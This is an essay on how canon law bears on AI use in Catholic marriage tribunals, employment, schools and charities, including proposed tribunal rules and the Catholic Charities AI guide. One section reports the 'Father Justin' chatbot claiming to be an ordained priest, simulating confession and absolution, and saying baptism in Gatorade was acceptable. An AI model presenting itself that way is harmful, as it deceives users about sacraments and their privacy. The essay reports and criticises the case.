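According to The Pillar, some Vatican officials have speculated that AI could end the use of written questionnaires, because it raises doubts about the authenticity of written testimony. The site adds that this would bring tribunals closer to following procedural law. It is right about the law, but the change would take a lot of staff time. A tribunal with 200 new cases a year, each with two parties and three witnesses, would have to hold 1,000 interviews a year, or about four every working day. That workload might increase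 the pressure on tribunals to use AI for other tasks.

To hear people more easily, a tribunal can appoint more auditors, who may be lay people, or, under canon 1418, ask a tribunal near the witness to take the testimony. Palumbo asked in 2022 whether the time had come for remote proceedings, and a video call would at least let an auditor ask follow-up questions. Tribunals could still use the questionnaire to prepare for a short interview about the disputed points.

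### Confidential files and outside software

A marriage file may contain a couple's sexual history, psychological reports and accusations of violence. Canon 1455 binds judges and tribunal staff to secrecy in all criminal trials, and in other trials, including nullity cases, whenever revealing something from the proceedings could harm the parties. *Le secret d'office du juge ecclésiastique* (Saint-Louis, 2017), a doctoral thesis on the canon, relates this duty to the Vatican's rules on the pontifical secret. Eastern Catholic tribunals have a parallel duty under canon 1113 of their own code (IntraText, *CCEO*).

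It is debatable whether uploading a file to a chatbot "reveals" it if no human at the company reads it. But some services let their staff review conversations or use them to train later models, and any company can suffer a data breach, so a judge could not rule out harm to Maria or Daniel. The safer reading is that canon 1455 forbids uploading an identifiable file unless the tribunal has a contract that prohibits such access.

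The secrecy of the judges' discussion is stricter, because it applies whether or not disclosure would cause harm. Canon 1455 always protects the discussion and the opinions the judges express in it, and canon 1609 requires their written conclusions to remain secret. A judge who asks a public chatbot to reconcile three colleagues' draft opinions breaks that secrecy even if the drafts contain no names.

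Mioli proposes two technical solutions. A tribunal could replace names and other personal details on an offline computer before sending anything out, as he did for his experiment, or it could run a freely available model on its own machine without an internet connection. The second protects people better, because changing the names does not disguise the story. In a small town, a few details about a nurse, a wedding in 2014 and a dispute over children might identify Maria to anyone who knew her.

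The parties are harder to control than tribunal staff because canon 1455 does not automatically bind them to secrecy. A spouse may inspect the acts and then describe them to a chatbot at home. The judge can ask the parties, witnesses and advocates to swear secrecy if disclosure could damage someone's reputation or cause conflict. The oath should now mention AI services, since many people do not think of typing into a chatbot as telling anyone.

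### The debate among canon lawyers

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that software may not decide a case. They disagree about how close it may come to the evidence.

According to Mioli's summary, Elena Di Bernardo, who teaches canonical procedure at the Pontifical Lateran University, would let AI manage documents, find precedents and connect data within a case. She objects to using it to generate arguments or assessments because, in her view, it cannot search for the truth, has no conscience with which to weigh evidence, and produces a digital "pseudo-truth". Santoro, Palumbo and Gravino argue similarly in a 2024 book that canonical justice depends on listening, prayer and discussion among judges. The Pillar found that many tribunal staff see little place for generative AI in their legal work, though some disagree.

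Paolo Aponte, a Venezuelan priest who works as a defender of the bond in Belgium, would allow much more. In a 2025 book, he suggests that AI could map contradictions between witnesses, compare psychological reports with testimony and draft routine decrees. He argues that a first check by software could reduce the effects of fatigue and unconscious prejudice. But he advises against generally using AI to write tribunal sentences, because software cannot reach moral certitude. He also built the other system in Mioli's experiment, Canonicus AI, a free version of ChatGPT adapted for marriage cases.

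Mioli, an advocate at the Rota, sides mostly with Aponte. He argues that Di Bernardo's objections apply to AI as a judge but not to AI as a tool that a judge checks. In his test, Canonicus AI compared the statements of the husband and his two brothers. It flagged that one brother remembered explicit talk of separation and divorce, while the other recalled only that the couple would go their separate ways. It also identified seven gaps in the evidence and suggested further questions, some of which Mioli considered unnecessary. Both systems reached the same conclusion as the real court, that the marriage was null.

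The table of statements sounds useful, and a judge can check each entry against the file. The agreement on the verdict is much weaker evidence of usefulness. Mioli tested one simple case, in which the wife did not contest the petition and the couple had lived together for less than a year. On the 2002 figures, a program that answered "null" every time would have been right in more than four out of five cases.

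The two systems also reached the same verdict despite disagreeing about the arguments. Canonicus AI rated the defender of the bond's observations the most coherent, while NotebookLM described them as thin and partly based on a misreading of the facts. Mioli is impressed that Canonicus AI could prefer the defender's reasoning and still rule against him. It could equally mean that the systems' assessments had little to do with their verdicts. A better test would use dozens of contested cases, including many in which the judges upheld the marriage, and count the contradictions that software and people each missed.

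NotebookLM also drew on material outside the document it was given, which matters for canon 1608. In a preliminary test, Mioli gave it a single Rota judgment, and it explained the case partly by reference to a canon on fear that was not in the judgment. When he asked about this, it attributed the point to its training. Mioli was reassured because the point was sound canon law. Using outside sources is reasonable for legal points, since judges may learn the law from any source. But a fact from outside the acts would be a problem, because the parties would have had no chance to answer it.

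Mioli finds AI "relatively useful" but not indispensable, and accepts that an experienced judge can do everything it does, though more slowly. The commenter on The Pillar's article who accepted AI research for homilies also approved of software that organises information for tribunal officials. This middle position seems the most defensible, provided that the software does not tell the judge whom to believe. The Vatican City State's rule for its own courts sets roughly the same limit.

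### When AI use could void a sentence

A party who thinks a sentence is wrong can appeal. One who thinks it is legally void can bring a *complaint of nullity*, which challenges the validity of the sentence, not the marriage. Canon 1620 lists irreparable defects. A party can bring a complaint about one of these within ten years, and can raise it as a defence at any time. Canon 1622 lists repairable defects, for which the limit is three months.

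Neither list mentions AI. The table applies the existing canons to some likely situations.

| What happened | Probable result | Canons |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use AI to index the file or transcribe testimony, and a notary checks and signs the record | The sentence is valid | 1567, 1569 |
| No notary signs a machine transcript on which the sentence depends | Repairable nullity | 1437, 1622 no. 5 |
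| A judge uploads the file to a public chatbot but decides the case properly | The sentence is valid, but the judge may face a penalty | 1455, 1457 |
| The judge relies on AI-supplied facts that the parties never saw | Irreparable nullity if this denied a party the right of defence | 1598, 1620 no. 7 |
| The sentence contains no reasons for the decision | Repairable nullity | 1622 no. 2 |
| The reasons include an invented precedent | Grounds for appeal, but probably not nullity | 1628, 1680 |
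| A chatbot chooses the outcome and the judge signs without reading the file | Disputed | 124, 1608 |

The third row is a case of misconduct. Under canon 1457, the competent authority can punish judges who break secrecy or harm the parties through grave negligence, and the penalties include removal from office. *Dignitas Connubii*, the Holy See's (2005) instruction on nullity cases in diocesan tribunals, also allows a bishop to bar an incompetent or negligent advocate from his tribunal.

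Ramos-Zaga argues that a marriage tribunal's sentence is invalid if AI made the decision or helped to determine it. Canon 124 requires every legal act to contain its essential elements, and in his view human deliberation is one of them. He compares such a sentence to a wedding at which someone says the vows without meaning them, because both look complete from outside but lack the necessary act of will. He even suggests that such a sentence may never have legally existed.

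This is persuasive if the judge did not deliberate at all, but much less so if AI "helped to determine" the decision. Ramos-Zaga allows AI to supply analysis while a judge deliberates, and it would be very difficult to show when that analysis became part of the decision. He is also inconsistent about the burden of proof, placing it first on whoever defends the act and later on whoever challenges it. The second position fits canon 124 better, because the canon presumes that an act is valid if its outward elements are in order.

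The consequences are another reason to read the invalidity rules narrowly. Suppose Maria wins, remarries and has a child, and years later a former clerk reveals that one judge used a chatbot's summary. If that were enough to void the sentence, her second marriage would be in doubt because of something she didn't know about and couldn't have prevented. Daniel would still have a remedy under a narrow reading. Rulings on whether people are married never become absolutely final, and canon 1681 lets him ask a higher court to reopen the case if he has new and serious evidence or arguments.

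A challenger would usually struggle to prove anything. The judges' conclusions are secret, and a chatbot conversation may leave no trace in the file. Daniel would need an admission, a witness or a record of how the tribunal used the software.

### What a workable rule would contain

Aponte would like bishops' conferences to set the rules, with oversight from the Vatican. Mioli prefers a circular letter from the Apostolic Signatura, the Vatican court that supervises other tribunals, because national rules could differ. His proposal makes more sense for nullity cases, since the same canons apply from country to country and parties can appeal to the Rota from anywhere. The letter could be short:

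1. Judges read the full acts and write down their own provisional view before they look at any generated analysis of the evidence.
2. AI may transcribe, translate, index and compare statements, and every entry in a comparison refers to a page in the acts. A person checks anything that enters the record.
3. AI does not assess credibility, propose the outcome or write the reasons. A judge may use it to correct the language of finished reasons, on an approved system.
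4. Someone questions the parties and important witnesses live. Anyone who submits written answers states whether AI helped and how.
5. Case files go only into software that the tribunal has approved, preferably on its own machines. The judges' opinions never go into an outside service.
6. If a judge wants to rely on a generated comparison of the evidence, the parties and the defender of the bond see it first and can correct it.
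7. The tribunal records which tools it used in each case and for what.

The first item would take judges the most time, because they could no longer read a summary instead of the evidence. It would also do the most to protect moral certitude, because a judge who already has a view of the evidence can more easily notice that a summary has dropped Luis's "yet".

The Signatura could monitor AI use through the yearly returns that tribunals already send it. The standard form, the Holy See's *Annual Report on the State and Activity of Tribunals*, could ask which AI tools they use and whether anyone has complained. A circular letter could not add a new ground for the nullity of a sentence, however, because only a law can make an act void. Leo could settle the disputed case by amending canon 1620 to void any sentence signed by a judge who did not personally decide it. The amendment would cover a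 judge who left the decision to a clerk as well as one who left it to a chatbot.

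## AI and the Church's employees, students and clients

Most people who encounter AI in a Catholic institution will do so at work, at school or when seeking help. The Pillar asked in August whether employees, students and others may opt out when an institution uses AI for teaching, assessment, services or training. It also expected Church authorities to decide whether employees and officeholders can be required to use large language models, and whether workers who proceed at "a more human rate" should be penalised.

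Church law has no general rule on whether employees, students and clients may refuse AI. Vatican City's guidelines, which regulate AI in hiring, do not give staff a right to refuse it either. The answer may depend on the person. A teacher who refuses AI wants to control how she does her job, while a man asking a Catholic charity for help with his rent may want to talk to a human being.

### Leo on work and on humanlike chatbots

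In his August speech, Leo XIV warned against subordinating workers' dignity to "the optimization of systems". The sentence cites nos. 95, 150 and 171 of the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, but the quoted phrase does not come from it.

A Catholic home-care service could easily do what he describes. Suppose its scheduling software allows twenty minutes per visit, and a carer stays for forty because a client has just lost her husband. The software records a delay, and the carer's manager marks her down for it. The service has then penalised her for something it presumably wants carers to do. More generally, *Antiqua et nova*, the Vatican's 2025 doctrinal note on AI, says that AI often makes workers adapt to the speed of machines and can leave them with fewer skills, more surveillance and more repetitive tasks.

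None of this amounts to a right to refuse AI. The home-care service could keep the software and still respect Leo's principle by allowing longer visits.

Leo objects to humanlike chatbots mainly because of their effect on relationships. In his January 2026 message for World Communications Day, he wrote that systems that simulate voices, faces, empathy and friendship intrude on the deepest level of communication between people. He also warned against technology that exploits people's need for relationships, and proposed regulation to keep people from becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Catholic Charities USA's *An Exciting and Fearsome Tool* (2026), an ethics guide for the charities' leaders, quotes these passages at length.

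On this view, a chatbot can do harm even if all its answers are correct, because a lonely client may come to believe that it cares about him. An institution that took this seriously would tell people when they are dealing with software and give them a way to reach a person. Leo has not legally required Church bodies to do either.

### What canon law already requires

Canon 1286 of the Code of Canon Law, the main rule for Church employers, applies to the administrators of Church property, such as a parish priest or the head of a Catholic charity. The Vatican's text requires them to "observe meticulously" the civil laws on labour and social policy, in line with the Church's principles, and to pay employees enough to provide for themselves and their dependents. The canon lawyer Francis Morrisey notes that just wages belong more to moral theology and social teaching than to canon law, but that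 the Code refers to them here.

Canon 1286 makes national labour law binding under canon law too. If a country requires employers to consult staff before they introduce monitoring software, a diocese that skips the consultation also breaks canon law. Where national law gives workers no such protection, the canon adds only general principles, which a manager and an employee could interpret quite differently.

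The wage rule is the most important one for slower workers. Suppose a caseworker who writes her own notes completes eight files a day, while colleagues using AI complete twelve. If their employer paid by the file, she would earn a third less, and her pay might fall below what her family needs. Canon 1286 would forbid pay that low. Canon 231 separately gives lay people who work for the Church a right to decent pay. But neither canon stops the employer from promoting the faster colleagues or declining to renew her contract.

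Canon 231 also obliges lay people in Church service to acquire the training their role requires and to work conscientiously and diligently. A diocese could reasonably cite it to make a course on AI compulsory, even for staff who then choose not to use the software. Attending a course is a much smaller demand than using a chatbot every day.

Canon 220 of the Code of Canon Law forbids anyone to damage a person's good reputation unlawfully or to violate their right to privacy. A school that pasted a pupil's counselling notes into a public chatbot would probably break this rule, although the canon does not mention data or software.

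Many pupils and clients of Catholic institutions are not Catholic, and canon lawyers differ on how far canon 220 protects them. *Prawo do intymności a sakrament pokuty w KPK z 1983 roku*, a Polish study of privacy and confession, holds that the right to privacy follows from human dignity and belongs to every person. On a narrower reading, people outside the Church have only a moral claim. The difference matters less because the canon is phrased as a prohibition. A Catholic headteacher must obey it whoever the pupil is, though a non-Catholic pupil might find it harder to bring a complaint before a Church court.

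Canon 213 is the closest thing Catholics now have to a right to refuse AI. It gives them a right to help from their pastors, especially the word of God and the sacraments. A parish could let a chatbot give out Mass times, but if it also sent everyone who asked to speak to a priest to the chatbot, parishioners could fairly object that it was denying them this right. Canon 221 lets them defend their rights before the competent Church authority, and canon 223 lets that authority regulate, for the common good, how they exercise those rights.

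### The Catholic Charities guide

Catholic Charities agencies across the United States provide services such as disaster relief, counselling and help for immigrants. Some are separate non-profit corporations and others are diocesan departments. Catholic Charities USA published its AI guide for them on 13 August 2026 and describes it as "not intended to be prescriptive". The guide gives leaders questions to ask before they adopt a product, so an agency that ignores it breaks no rule. Its text dates from April 2026, before the encyclical, and relies on *Antiqua et nova*, statements by Francis and Leo, and letters from the American bishops.

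Its most specific advice concerns chatbots. Agencies should make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine, and Catholic Charities USA suggests how:

- do not give the software a name, a gender or a fictional personality;
- do not let it call itself "I" or "me";
- do not let it express emotions, as in "I'm proud of you";
- do not let it claim human activities, as in "I'm thinking" or "I apologize".

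Most commercial chatbots break at least the second of these by default, so an agency would have to instruct the software to write differently and test whether it does. The effort seems worthwhile for a chatbot that talks with clients in distress, but it is harder to justify for one that helps an accountant with spreadsheets, since the accountant is unlikely to mistake it for a colleague.

The guide warns agencies not to profile clients only on their past behaviour, because people can change. For example, a program that ranked applicants for emergency housing by missed appointments would penalize a woman who missed hers while escaping a violent husband. Staff remain responsible for any decision they make with AI. On client data, the guide cites Catholic Charities USA's own AI policy, which does use mandatory language. It requires a thorough evaluation of a tool's security, including its privacy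 policy, terms of use and reputation, before anyone uses it.

The guide has a section on human contact, based on the idea that charity workers should meet and accompany the people they serve. AI may bring isolated people together or direct them to services run by humans, but it should not replace the relationship. The guide sets no minimum standard for human contact, such as an interview with a person before an agency refuses help. It also lists mental health services and client intake among the areas where AI may bring benefits, although these are two of the places where a client might most want a person. An agency short of staff could cite either passage to support its plans.

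The guide also gives leaders fourteen questions about the worldviews and financial incentives of AI developers, including whether they oppose regulation or think AI may become conscious and deserve rights. Few large suppliers would do well on all fourteen, and the guide does not specify how many bad answers should rule out a product. A small agency would probably learn more from the supplier's contract than from these questions.

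The guide recommends that leaders consult employees before introducing AI and not impose it on them. It reasons from subsidiarity that staff know their own jobs best, and quotes the American bishops' 2025 Labor Day statement, which makes the same point. Consultation could prevent many disputes, since a caseworker, for example, may know that a note-taking program misses what clients say through an interpreter. But the employer still makes the decision, and the guide gives neither staff nor clients a right to opt out.

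The guide notes that canon law already requires Catholic charities to follow Catholic principles and bars them from accepting commitments that conflict with those principles, and that bishops oversee their compliance. A bishop could therefore require the agencies in his diocese to adopt the guide's rules on chatbots and client data, and could add a right to a human interview, which the guide does not include.

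### A chatbot that claimed to be a priest

In April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay organisation in San Diego that explains and defends Catholic teaching, released an AI character called "Father Justin", with a grey beard and clerical dress. It addressed users as "my child" or "my dear friend", according to America (2024), and a representative of Catholic Answers said the character's answers came from the Church's tradition and teaching.

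The character soon claimed powers that no software has. Katie Conrad, an English professor in Kansas, reported on 24 April that it had told her a living bishop had ordained it and that it could hear her confession, absolve her and marry her. When the Catholic agency OSV News asked whether it could forgive sins, it replied that as a priest it had the authority to forgive them. Church Times reported that it answered some questions from a journalist at The Pillar correctly, but also took the journalist through a simulated confession that ended with absolution and a penance. According to Futurism, it told another user that it was acceptable to baptise a baby in Gatorade, although Catholic baptism requires water.

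Catholic Answers responded to criticism of the priest character within days, removing the title "Father" and promising a new lay character within about a week. It declined to call the change laicisation, the process by which a priest loses the clerical state, because the character had never been a priest. The chatbot became "Justin", a "lay theologian".

The change dealt with the most serious problem, since a user is much less likely to confess to a lay theologian. But a chatbot called Justin still has a name, a gender and a profession, so it would fail the first item of the Catholic Charities advice. Changing the character from a priest to a layman also does not make its answers more accurate on questions such as the one about Gatorade.

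### Why software cannot absolve

Under canon 965 of the Code of Canon Law, only a priest can administer the sacrament of penance. Canon 966 requires both ordination and a *faculty*, meaning authorisation to hear the confessions of the people concerned, for absolution to be valid. A chatbot has neither, and a bishop could not validly ordain one, because canon 1024 allows only baptised men to be validly ordained.

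The exceptions do not allow an AI program to absolve anyone. In danger of death any priest can absolve, even one who has lost his faculty to hear confessions, according to the Holy See's Catechism. An emergency therefore still requires a priest. Neither a layman who recites the formula of absolution perfectly nor a program that generates it can absolve anyone.

A person who believed an AI's absolution was valid might put off going to a real confession. He would also lose the secrecy of confession. Canon law forbids a priest, under the gravest penalties, to reveal what a penitent tells him. The Father Justin app let users download a transcript of the session, and no such rule covered any copy the provider might have kept.

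Canon 1379 punishes a person who attempts to give absolution without being able to, or who pretends to administer a sacrament. Software cannot commit a crime under canon law, but someone who deliberately built an imitation of confession might be guilty of pretending to administer a sacrament. Judges must interpret penal laws narrowly, however, so a developer whose chatbot produced an unplanned absolution would probably escape punishment.

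### Rules for a chatbot that speaks for the Church

Canon 216 forbids any undertaking to call itself Catholic without the consent of the competent Church authority. A bishop could use this canon against a Catholic organisation whose chatbot misleads people, although it is debatable whether a single product counts as an undertaking. He has no practical way to enforce it against a software company with no ties to the Church. Canon 827 requires approval for catechisms, but a censor cannot review a chatbot's answers in advance, as with a catechism, because the chatbot composes them as people ask.

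The bishop could still approve the documents that the chatbot relies on, have theologians test it with several hundred questions, and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Magisterium AI, another Catholic chatbot, already has some outside supervision. On Point's *Why the pope wants to 'disarm' AI* mentions that its scholarly advisory board includes Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics in Rome. Such a board can advise a company but, unlike a bishop, cannot order Catholics to stop using the product's name in parishes.

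A diocesan rule could forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as priests or religious sisters, or from using the words of a sacrament as if celebrating one. If a user began to confess, the chatbot would have to explain that it cannot absolve, ask the user not to enter more details and show where to find a priest. It would also have to refer urgent matters, such as thoughts of suicide, to a person or an emergency service. The office that offers the chatbot should be responsible for meeting these requirements, and could switch the chatbot off if it failed to meet them.

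### A school that grades essays with AI

Suppose an English teacher at a diocesan secondary school has 120 students who each write six essays a year. She spends 15 minutes on each of the 720 essays, or 180 hours in all. The school buys software that can suggest a grade and comments.

Under an opt-out rule, the software grades every essay except those of students whose families object, which the teacher grades. Under a human-review rule, the software makes suggestions for every essay, but the teacher reads each one and decides the grade. She might then need ten minutes per essay, since reading takes up most of the grading time.

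| | Opt-out | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the grade | The software, or the teacher if the family objects | The teacher |
| Teacher's time if 12 families object | 18 hours | 120 hours |
| Teacher's time if 60 families object | 90 hours | 120 hours |
| Whose essays the software processes | Those of families who do not object | Everyone's |
| Likely failure | Families do not know about the choice or fear annoying the teacher | The teacher accepts suggestions without reading properly |

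The opt-out saves more time, but it protects only the students whose parents read the letter from school and feel able to object. Recent immigrants may be least likely to do either. The opt-out also creates two grading standards. If the teacher graded more generously than the software, families would have a reason to opt out that had nothing to do with AI. The school could check for this by having her grade a sample of 30 essays without seeing the software's grades, which would take seven and a half hours.

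Human review protects every student from the software's grading errors, but it still takes the teacher about two thirds of the time she originally spent grading. Having saved 60 hours, she would also be tempted to save more. If she spent three minutes on each essay, she would finish in 36 hours and mostly confirm the software's proposed grades. She could guard against this by deciding on a grade before she looks at the suggestion, just as a tribunal judge might assess the evidence before reading a summary of it.

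Having a teacher check the grade does not protect the student's privacy, because the software has already processed the essay. A student who writes about her parents' divorce, or about losing her faith, may not want any company to have the text. The school could keep such assignments out of the software, so that she would not have to draw attention to herself by objecting.

Under canon 226, parents have the right and a very serious duty to educate their children. This is a good reason to tell them about the software and listen to their objections, but it hardly gives each family a veto over a grading tool, any more than over a textbook. Parents have a stronger case for refusing an AI tutor that talks with their child, because human review of grades would not change that experience. The school could easily offer a printed exercise instead. It therefore makes sense to let families opt out of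 the tutor and to have a person review grades that count towards a student's record.

The teacher may also dislike the software and ignore its suggestions. If she still returns essays on time, the school has no good reason to penalise her for spending the extra 60 hours. If she returns them late, the school can hold her to the same deadline as everyone else, unless it shortened that deadline on the assumption that all teachers use AI.

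### The case against a general right to refuse

A right to refuse all AI would be almost impossible to define. Email filters, search engines and translation programs use AI, and an employee who avoided every such tool could do little office work. A right to refuse only chatbots would not cover software that ranks job applicants or sets a carer's schedule, which can affect people's lives much more.

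Refusing to use AI also burdens other people. If a caseworker refuses to use translation software, a client who speaks only Haitian Creole may wait days for an interpreter, or a colleague may have to take over the case. Some people with disabilities rely on AI to read, speak or move. An employer must be able to assign tools and tasks, and staff in a Catholic agency accept duties to its clients when they take the job.

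A more basic objection is that people with little power rarely use such rights. A man about to lose his home will probably accept any intake system that might lead to a rent payment. If the system is unfair, the agency should fix it or stop using it altogether. An opt-out could make the agency less likely to do either, because it could tell critics that clients were free to refuse.

Supporters of a general right to decline to deal with AI systems can reply that institutions often discover faults late, and that a person should not have to prove a system harmful before declining. Some employees will also have sincere moral objections. A worker who believes that a chatbot deceives grieving clients is objecting to something Leo has criticised. The agency could often reassign her with little difficulty, but it can do that case by case, without a general right.

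Narrower rights would meet most of these concerns. A client could ask to deal with a person before an agency refuses help, and a student could have a teacher reconsider any grade that software proposed. Employees could refuse to sign generated text they have not had time to check, or to let a chatbot pass for a human being. For slower workers, the fairest rule would be to set workloads that a competent person can meet without AI, wherever the job allows it, and to judge everyone by the quality of the result. This would give up part of the saving that made the software attractive, so a charity with a waiting list might reasonably hesitate.
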